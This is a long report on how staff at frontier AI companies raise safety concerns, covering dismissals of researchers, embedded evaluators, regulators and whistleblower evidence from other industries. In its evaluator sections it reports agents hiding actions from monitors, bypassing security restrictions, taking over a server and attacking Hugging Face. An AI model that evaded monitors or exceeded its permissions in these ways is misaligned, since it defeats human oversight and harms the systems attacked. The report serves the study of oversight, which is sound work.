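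OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. This is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would not tell the three researchers. Korbak says he received nothing in writing, and Balesni invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concerns. OpenAI's lawyers may have advised against it, since a written accusation becomes evidence in a lawsuit and could show how the company traces leaks. But if OpenAI has such strong evidence, a private letter would have been an easy way to challenge the researchers' claim that they had nothing to answer.

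### Since October

So far, there is no sign that any of the three has sued or that anyone independent of management has reviewed the dismissals. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said he would send OpenAI a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

A lawsuit could be difficult because California's SB 53 might protect the researchers' warnings to their managers but does not cover their messages to METR or Greenblatt. The researchers would want to show that OpenAI dismissed them for the warnings, while OpenAI would want to show that the messages were the reason.

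The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. However, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three researchers consider the access much narrower than Altman had promised.

Their request for clear rules on outside contacts has been partly met. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* explains the arrangement with one of the four, Apollo Research. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Employees now know the rules for talking to Apollo, but they cannot tell its assessors about a manager's decision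 without the company finding out.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks after an internal investigation. It was unclear what either was accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner gave his account on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that June, saying he had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop the Chinese Communist Party from stealing its key algorithms. After he shared his concerns with the board, HR gave him a formal warning, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. HR also called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive", according to Tech Newsday's *Former OpenAI employee alleges plan for AGI bidding war*.

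The alleged leak concerned a different document. Aschenbrenner had written down ideas about future safety and security measures and sent them to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI later found the document when it searched his computer. HR objected that the document gave 2027 to 2028 as a date for artificial general intelligence, which HR considered confidential. Aschenbrenner said that staff often asked outsiders for comments in this way. NDTV's *The former employee was questioned by a lawyer about his views* reports him as saying that OpenAI made it very explicit that the security memo was a major reason for his dismissal. He also says the company told him that he would have got a warning if not for the memo.

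That July, an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that they had not led to his departure. She said the company disagreed with many of his claims, including those about its security.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, it is unusually strong evidence of retaliation, because employers almost never tell people they were fired for warning the board. But only he has described that conversation in public. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi cautions that Aschenbrenner's story may leave things out, and mentions that his refusal to sign the staff letter demanding the board's resignation during the November 2023 crisis may also have caused friction. His managers could have held the leak, the memo, his perceived disloyalty or all three against him.

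### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after she had been on leave. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let verified adults create erotica with ChatGPT. *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. She told the newspaper that the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, and praised her contributions.

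Like Beiermeister, an advisory council on well-being had doubts about adult mode and asked OpenAI to reconsider it. But even if she was right about the feature, outsiders could not infer from that how she treated a colleague. OpenAI also has a better excuse for silence here than in the October case, because the man who complained is entitled to privacy and protection from retaliation, and the company could hardly defend its decision in detail without exposing him.

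### Why outsiders can rarely tell

Employees without access to a company's secrets have little to warn about, so many of its loudest critics will be among the people best placed to leak. Korbak and Balesni were worried about the designs of future models, which are among OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets. They could hardly explain that worry to an outsider in detail without coming close to those secrets.

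Dismissals can look more suspicious than they are when the company has investigated a group made up mostly of critics. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom openly criticise its safety record. Fifty employees work with outside evaluators, and 40 of them are critics, because most of the 50 are safety staff. After a leak to an evaluator, the company investigates the 50 and dismisses three for real breaches. Even if critics break the rules no more often than anyone else and the company treats everyone alike, the chance that all three are critics is about 50% (40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48). If the company had picked three people at random from its whole staff, the chance would have been about one in a thousand. Someone who reads that a company has dismissed three critics at once will probably have the second figure in mind, although the first is closer to the truth.

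The timing of a dismissal is a poor guide to whether it was retaliation. Korbak says he had been raising concerns for months, so he would have raised one recently whenever OpenAI dismissed him. A long gap between a concern and a dismissal wouldn't rule out retaliation either, because a resentful manager can wait for a better excuse.

The timing of a dismissal is stronger evidence of its motive when the dismissal prevents something specific. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, says the company dismissed him in September 2025, before a safety presentation he was due to give to its leaders. He is suing in California, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). So far these are only his allegations, but the lawsuit could produce messages showing when xAI decided to dismiss him and whether the people who decided knew about the presentation.

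Unless there is a lawsuit, the company holds nearly all the evidence about a dismissal. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. They also largely control what the public learns about dismissals, although the people they dismiss can speak too. Those former employees may leave out embarrassing details or not know what the company found.

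### Punishing a real breach selectively

A dismissal can be retaliation even if the employee broke a rule. Suppose a company bans unapproved messaging apps and 30 of its researchers use one anyway. Managers check the phones of the three who complain most about safety, find the app and dismiss them. The company could truthfully say they broke a clear policy, but it would have ignored the breach if they had kept quiet.

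Aschenbrenner's account fits this pattern. He admits sharing the document, but says he was dismissed rather than warned because of his memo to the board. In the October case, Korbak says that many people in Silicon Valley use disappearing messages as a basic security measure. If so, OpenAI's objection to Signal does little to explain why these three lost their jobs.

Uneven treatment can have innocent explanations. An investigation into a leak has to start with people who knew the secret and talked to outsiders. Deleting messages is also more serious when they concern an incident under investigation, because a company that expects lawsuits normally has a legal duty to keep relevant records. OpenAI has not said that this was its reason. Without the messages, the researchers may also be unable to show that they told Greenblatt nothing secret.

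OpenAI questioned other staff in the same investigation, so it probably has the evidence to settle this point. It could check whether any of them also used Signal to talk to outsiders, what they shared, and whether they still work at the company.

### The chilling effect

What a dismissal makes colleagues afraid to do depends on why they think it happened. If an engineer at OpenAI thinks Korbak lost his job for talking to METR, she will be wary of talking to METR. She will be just as wary if OpenAI actually dismissed him for something far worse that it cannot disclose. If a company punishes a critic but convinces everyone that he was a thief, his colleagues may not become any more afraid to criticise it.

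Official denials do little to change such beliefs. thezvi points out that OpenAI would have expressed support for open debate and outside assessors whether or not it meant it. Staff will learn more from how the company treats the next person who criticises it.

Much of the evidence that these dismissals frightened staff comes from the dismissed researchers. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is probably reporting real conversations, but the people who contact a dismissed friend are unlikely to be typical. Pamela Mishkin, a former employee, warned staff at every AI company that they could lose their jobs at any moment, though this was her opinion of the dismissals. thezvi notes that current OpenAI staff stayed silent. Some may have been afraid, and others may have believed the company or felt they knew too little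 to comment.

At least some staff already feared that speaking out could harm their careers. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's treatment of a small non-profit "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" (Fortune, 2025). He was still among OpenAI's signatories of the pacing petition the following summer, so he apparently did not lose his job for speaking out.

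The October dismissals did not silence everyone. A month later, people familiar with the safety debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke anonymously to Mills. Their anonymity may be a sign that staff are reluctant to object openly. If staff stop objecting by name in meetings and talk to journalists instead, the company gets more leaks and fewer useful warnings.

OpenAI could measure the effect of the dismissals much better than outsiders can. It could compare the number of safety concerns staff raised in the three months before the dismissals with the number in the three months after, and ask in an anonymous survey whether people had avoided talking to an outside evaluator. A fall in reports might not mean that the dismissals had discouraged staff, because the number may have been unusually high in the months after the Hugging Face attack.

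Some deterrence is intentional, since every AI company wants its staff to be afraid of leaking model designs. But employees who don't know exactly what the company forbids will also avoid things it permits, such as telling an assessor that a test looks weak.

### What would make a dismissal credible

A company could start by giving the employee written reasons that name the rule broken, what the employee did and when. The company would not have to publish the document, but the employee could, and someone who complained of retaliation while refusing to show it would lose a lot of sympathy. Companies have an incentive not to give reasons. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him plainly what he had done wrong, and thezvi observes that this made the company look worse. A board that wanted written reasons would therefore have to require them in every case, so that managers could not omit them when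 they were embarrassing.

Someone independent of management could also review the evidence before the dismissal became final. In the meantime, the company could suspend the employee on full pay and cut off their system access, so that a real leaker could do no more damage. The reviewer would hear the employee's answer and ask whether the company would have dismissed a colleague who had not raised concerns for the same thing. The reviewer could publish a one-paragraph conclusion without revealing secrets.

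Hiring outside lawyers is not enough if staff are afraid to talk to them. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the inquiry into Altman after the 2023 crisis gave employees no way to share information confidentially. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could appoint the reviewer in cases involving safety staff.

Staff also need clear rules before they talk to evaluators. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic has since told its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures. Employees can follow a rule like that without guessing, and a company can enforce it without seeming to have invented it afterwards. But the list must be short and specific, because a category such as "sensitive information" would still leave staff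 guessing.

Finally, a company would have to **treat comparable breaches alike** and let someone check that it does. It could publish yearly figures on how many employees it caught using unapproved apps or sharing documents outside the company, and how many of them it warned or dismissed. If the numbers were too small to publish safely, an independent reviewer could examine the individual cases and report only whether critics had been treated more harshly. If OpenAI could show that it had also dismissed an employee who had never raised safety concerns, and had done so over the same kind of Signal chats, that would help its credibility more than another statement.

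## Taking a concern outside the company

An employee who no longer trusts the company's own channels can tell a lawyer, a regulator, an outside evaluator or the public. It usually makes sense to start with whoever needs the least information and disclose more later if necessary, because she can't take a disclosure back.

### Confidential advice

A lawyer who does not work for the company can tell an employee which laws cover her concern, where to send it and what to leave out. The lawyer normally has to keep the conversation secret. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets also covers confidential disclosures to a lawyer, but only when they are made to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the danger breaks no law, she should first describe it to the lawyer without technical details.

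Several non-profits can help. The blog Astral Codex Ten recommends Psst, which lets worried tech workers talk to a lawyer over Signal. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service suits someone who wants an expert's view on whether the danger is real. *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (Scorah and Petras, 2026) calls for secure channels between insiders and people who can act on their information, such as state attorneys general and journalists. Scorah and Petras co-founded Psst and, more recently, Back Channel, an alliance for AI accountability.

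Advice is most useful before an employee has done anything else. Astral Codex Ten warns that companies check how often each person opened a document that later leaked, because people tend to reread a document while agonising over whether to report it. It also describes the classic mistake of complaining internally and then blowing the whistle when nothing happens, which makes it easy for the company to guess that the same person did both.

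An employee who complains internally is easier to identify if she later takes the concern outside the company. But the 2024 open letter and New York's law both call for staff to try the company first, and a written internal complaint can help prove retaliation later. She therefore has to choose between being hard to identify and having a stronger legal case, and she can only make that choice properly if she sees a lawyer before her first complaint.

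None of these organisations can stop a model, and there seems to be no public case in which their advice led an AI company to change course, although good advice would often leave no public record. Scorah and Petras wrote in April 2026 that recent disclosures by whistleblowers had not put "any meaningful brakes on AI development", and partly blamed weak laws.

### Regulators

The European AI Office opened an online reporting tool at the end of November 2025. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. The European Office of Cyprus' *Commission launches whistleblower tool for AI Act* adds that the tool is encrypted and lets the AI Office send progress updates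 to the person who reported.

The European Commission opened its AI whistleblower tool about eight months before EU whistleblower law covered breaches of the AI Act. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* pointed out that anyone who used it in that period risked retaliation. Companies that build products on another developer's model can use a separate channel to complain about the developer's security, incident reporting or risk assessment, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*.

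The AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and restrict the model's sale in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR has a contract to advise it on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, which gives it some help in judging technical warnings. But the Office would struggle to stop a training run in San Francisco. The Commission also does not appear to have announced any action that began with a report through the whistleblower tool.

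California's attorney general is closer to most frontier AI staff and can sue. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. Staff are well placed to spot such statements because they can compare what the company publishes with what happens at work.

The November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI shows some of what the office can ask for. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If the court treated each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant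 would owe $200,000. If it instead counted each of the 17,000 actions that Not For Private Gain says the agents took during the Hugging Face attack, each defendant would owe $42.5 million. A court order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than either sum.

However, the lawsuit does not show what a staff report can achieve, because nothing public suggests that an employee prompted the inquiry. The figure of 80 came from OpenAI itself, and the state served a subpoena in October. An employee could still help the inquiry. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency. The state's annual summaries of employee reports, which start in 2027, may show whether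 anyone has used this route.

It is harder to know what a federal agency would do with a warning. Since June 2026, the US government has asked companies to let it examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the standards for these voluntary reviews are confidential, and that neither side has to publish the results or say that a review took place. An engineer who told the government about a skipped test would not know whether its reviewers had asked for that test, and might never find out what they did about the warning.

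### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. The idea is new to AI. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

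OpenAI ran a similar pilot from 21 July to 11 August. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

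OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose anything OpenAI removed. Outsiders therefore know that the monitoring had serious gaps, but not how well the rest of it worked.

In the same period, METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. This time they could state that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. The investigators had little time and many records to examine,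 so they depended on staff who knew where to look. The dispute over Korbak's contact with METR therefore matters to future evaluators too.

Anthropic announced much broader terms on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR is the only organisation at the highest of three levels:

- **Lowest level:** Evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
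- **Middle level:** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may publicly challenge.
- **Highest level:** Evaluators have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. These terms were apparently hard to get. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

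OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. The table compares OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, one of the four assessors it chose, with the terms of its summer pilot and Anthropic's terms for METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, with no end date announced | Two people for three weeks | Six people for four months |
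| Systems | About the same as Anthropic's risk teams | Internal code and documents, on devices that stayed in the building | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Staff | Employees may share information outside the forbidden categories | Some technical staff | Approved staff; others only with OpenAI's involvement |
| Publication | METR's own assessments, with no veto | A broad summary | Two reports |
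| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can contest in public | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose it | OpenAI may request them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

### What staff can tell an evaluator

Anthropic's employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). There are exceptions for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the company is encouraging staff to share.

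The engineer who found the skipped test could therefore tell METR about it. METR could look up the launch record itself and report that nobody had tested the current model, without mentioning her. She should first find out whether Anthropic can read her messages to METR, since the evaluators use company laptops. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

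The exceptions don't cover some important concerns. Suppose an employee is worried that a new design hides more of a model's reasoning, as Korbak and Balesni were at OpenAI. She could tell METR that the model had become harder to monitor, but not what in the architecture had caused this. If Anthropic's lawyers led an incident investigation, legal privilege might also prevent METR from seeing their conclusions.

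METR also has no duty to investigate what an employee tells it and cannot protect her from retaliation. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR tells its own staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. If a formal assessment doesn't include her concern, METR will probably not mention it publicly. Her best chance is to report a fact METR can verify from records. A complaint that managers dismissed her worries too quickly is much harder for METR to check and belongs with the company's board or a regulator.

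OpenAI staff have a worse route. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the US public broadcaster NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's agreement, quoted by thezvi, bars it from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

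A reasonable argument for this rule is that one employee's remark may be mistaken or out of date, and a published assessment gives it more authority than it would have in casual conversation. But the people best able to correct a false claim are also the people it may embarrass. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

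The assessors' tasks are also narrow. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce is checking the quality of tests that OpenAI uses after training, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. As thezvi observes, none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An engineer who reported that a team had ignored the Preparedness Framework might find that nobody was responsible for investigating.

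### Where an evaluator can take a serious finding

Charnock and colleagues set out four options for escalating what evaluators find:

1. There is no formal procedure.
2. The evaluator goes to a senior employee responsible for safety.
3. The evaluator goes to an independent oversight body, such as the board.
4. The evaluator goes to a government body.

They recommend making a senior employee formally accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns should then go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As embedded assessments mature, particularly serious concerns should go to a government if the company's own oversight fails. The researchers also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and companies to state publicly which recommendations they will adopt.

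This would help staff as well as evaluators. An evaluator who had confirmed an employee's warning could take it to the board without naming the employee. The board would get evidence that did not come through management, and would find it harder to dismiss the warning as one unhappy person's opinion.

The escalation process would need deadlines. In July, OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after responders found that agents had taken over a server. An evaluator who waited a week for an executive's answer would have reached the board only after agents had started breaking into Hugging Face. The evaluator and the company would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as the board failing to act. Otherwise, the company could always say it was still considering the matter.

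### The companies choose their own evaluators

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot refuse an examiner or choose a friendlier one. Reuters reports that experts worry about independence for this reason, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what its assessors investigate. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism.

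The evaluators differ in how much they depend on the companies. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from their employees, but it uses significant free access to the companies' models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it could keep operating if it lost a company's goodwill, but it would have less to study. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for the company's own researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

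Evaluators chosen by the company have still found embarrassing problems, as METR did at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The greater danger may be that the company also controls what they examine. If it expects one training run to look bad, it can give evaluators access to a different one, and their report could be completely honest but still miss the problem. Laws requiring outside audits would not necessarily fix this. Illinois's new law, for example, leaves each developer to hire its own auditor.

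### The right to warn

The 2024 open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff asked companies to commit to four principles. Several signatories were still working at OpenAI and stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). No frontier company appears to have adopted all four principles, but OpenAI and Anthropic now follow parts of them:

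| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use contracts or threats to vested equity to stop criticism about risk | Mostly; it dropped these terms in May 2024 | Mostly; it has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses this way |
| Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts | Partly; it has an anonymous line, but company staff handle the reports | Partly; it has an anonymous line, and staff can talk to METR |
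| Support open criticism to the public and these same bodies, while protecting trade secrets | In part; staff have criticised it publicly, but it restricts contact with evaluators | In part; staff have warned publicly about AI and can talk to METR |
| Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | No public commitment | No public commitment |

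The letter can't have caused the earliest of these changes, because both companies say they had started dropping their non-disparagement clauses before it appeared on 4 June 2024. Piper's article about the exit agreements is a much more likely cause of OpenAI's change. The letter and pressure from US senators may each have contributed to the reporting policies and contract promises that followed that autumn.

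Companies resist the fourth principle because it would sometimes let staff publish secrets, though the letter asks staff to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. The argument for going public when other processes have failed is that the danger may not involve breaking any law, the regulator may have no power over it, and the people investigating it may work for the executive who accepted the risk. The company also loses little by ignoring an internal report if staff can never go public.

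But somebody has to decide whether the other processes have failed. An employee may sincerely think they have failed after the company investigates and rejects their concern, even when the investigators were right. Companies would be more likely to accept the principle if an independent person made that decision within a fixed time, and if staff could publish only what was necessary to explain the danger.

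### How leaks help competitors and foreign states

A leak can help a competitor without containing any code or instructions. Other companies learned from The Information's September 2026 article on Astra that a technique for hiding more of a model's thinking can also make the model more powerful. That knowledge could have spread the practice that worried safety researchers. A foreign intelligence service could also learn from the article which projects to target.

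The article also did some good, because eight days later a senator's office was asking OpenAI about the risks of such designs. A confidential briefing to the same office might have prompted those questions without telling competitors anything. The risk of helping competitors is a good reason to approach officials before journalists when the danger depends on a technical secret, but it hardly justifies keeping quiet about a skipped test or a broken promise, since a rival could do little with that information.

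Information shared in confidence can still leak from whoever receives it. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators' work on company premises, vetting evaluators and making them wait before joining a competitor. These precautions would not protect documents that an employee sends to a journalist or a small non-profit.

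### The petition to slow down

Staff can also speak openly without revealing anything confidential. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Companies could hardly have punished so many people for signing.

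The petition did not quickly change government policy. CBS News later reported that the White House was still pressing on with advanced AI to stay ahead of China. The companies went further than the government. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Six companies also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, and in November Anthropic delayed training its next model.

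It is hard to say how much of this the petition caused. The Hugging Face attack became public the same month, and NPR links Altman's promise to the alarm that followed. OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the petition, so leaders already agreed with part of it. The petition's most plausible effect was to show executives that many of their own staff would support a slowdown, which made it less risky to propose one.

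Public pressure more plausibly explains a company's change of course when the company responds to a specific objection. According to Wiblin, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have stopped states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. After critics attacked the bill online, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, and the company said it would rewrite the section on state laws. Wiblin thinks the planned changes still give states too little power to halt a dangerous model, and has urged Anthropic's employees to keep objecting.

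### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic later in 2026. He wrote on X that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Coxon's post made national news, but no change at Anthropic or in government can clearly be traced to it. Anthropic's later delay addressed similar fears, but Amodei had been calling for caution himself.

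Resigning like this also removes a careful person from the company. Coxon can no longer object in a meeting, run another test or notice that someone has skipped one, and his replacement may worry less. Paul Christiano made the opposite choice when he joined OpenAI's board despite his doubts about the industry.

How much the company loses when an employee leaves depends on what she could have done by staying. An engineer who can still delay a launch gives up a lot by leaving, while one whose warnings managers have ignored for two years may give up very little. A departing employee's knowledge of the company also goes out of date quickly, and her NDA still applies, so she should have something worth saying as soon as she leaves. Astral Codex Ten notes that Psst can help staff consider other options, such as threatening to quit unless the company makes a particular change, which lets them stay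 if the threat works.

### Organising at work

Others want concerned staff to stay and act together. Astral Codex Ten reports that a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is supporting interested employees and exploring ways to organise. These employees could rely on the National Labor Relations Act, which covers even two workers acting together without a formal union. A company could not legally fire them for joining such a group, planning demands together or striking over their working conditions.

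The National Labor Relations Act would protect some safety demands, such as better whistleblower protection or more staff for a safety team. Demands about AI that automates research might also qualify, since it threatens researchers' jobs. But a strike over a dangerous model would not be protected if it had nothing to do with working conditions. Arguing that the model could cause human extinction probably wouldn't help, since the law requires harm to the workplace beyond the harm to everyone else. The Act also excludes supervisors, so it would not protect some of the most influential senior researchers.

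Astral Codex Ten argues that this may not matter much, because companies cannot easily replace dozens of leading researchers. OpenAI's staff showed this power in November 2023, when they threatened to leave unless Altman returned. But they were opposing a board decision, and a safety group could not count on the same support if it tried to stop a profitable model.

The most ambitious proposal is for staff at different companies to make agreements that their employers find hard to make. Suppose OpenAI's leaders want a design that hides more of a model's reasoning, and argue that Anthropic will build it if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's researchers could refuse to work on it if Anthropic's researchers promised to refuse too. Each company would then have less reason to fear that the other would build it first. Astral Codex Ten admits that this might be close to the legal limit, especially if executives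 were quietly using their staff to make the deal. Meta or a Chinese company could still build the design.

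## What other industries show about speaking up

AI companies have had formal reporting channels for only a few years and publish almost nothing about how staff use them. Banks, hospitals, airlines and NASA have decades more experience with hotlines, rewards and protected reports. The best statistics come from finance, where researchers can count lawsuits and fines. Air and space disasters are too rare for statistical study, but official investigators have established in detail who objected, when, and how their managers responded.

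### Hotlines and lawsuits

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US listed companies have had to give staff an internal way to report accounting problems. Many reports could mean that a company is badly run, or that staff trust the system and tell managers about problems early. Some executives worry that courts could demand records of the reports, or that people who expect to lose their jobs will file complaints to protect themselves.

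Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms. The data came from NAVEX, the vendor that also runs Anthropic's anonymous line. Companies whose staff filed more reports later faced fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts.

The two researchers gave effect sizes for an earlier version of the study in a 2018 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and one with a busier hotline than five in six others. Over the next three years, the company with the busier hotline had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. They found no evidence that busy hotlines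 led to more reports to regulators.

This doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue, and the researchers found that companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less. But the results are evidence against the idea that many reports mean a lot of trouble, since companies with many reports should then have faced more lawsuits.

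Most of the reports had little to do with the dangers that worry AI staff. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16% business integrity, 8% workplace safety and under 1% accounting. An AI company would need to count safety reports separately, because if it published only a total, readers could easily mistake a hundred complaints about managers for evidence that staff were raising safety concerns.

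### Who exposes fraud, and why

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media in 13%, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

That is well below the 40% that Ganz and Koch cite for whistleblowers in other industries. But Dyck and colleagues credited only whoever first exposed each scandal. They did not count Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower, because the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal had exposed the problem before her. They may also have missed employees who secretly tipped off a reporter.

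Employees who came forward often suffered for it. The employee stayed unnamed in 45% of the cases that employees exposed. Of those who were named, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. These are their own accounts, and they come from very large scandals, so the rate for ordinary reports is probably lower.

Money seems to persuade some people to speak up despite the risk. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30% of the money the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for other differences between industries. Successful claimants in their sample received $46.7 million on average.

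By contrast, they found no evidence that the legal protection in Sarbanes-Oxley brought more employees forward. Their data ended only two years after the law passed, so the protection may not have had time to work. Moberly found that employees rarely won their cases in those early years, which may also have discouraged others from coming forward.

Auditors changed much more. Their share of exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also just collapsed, so fear probably contributed. Still, auditors had a specific duty to look for fraud, and they found more of it when that duty became clearer.

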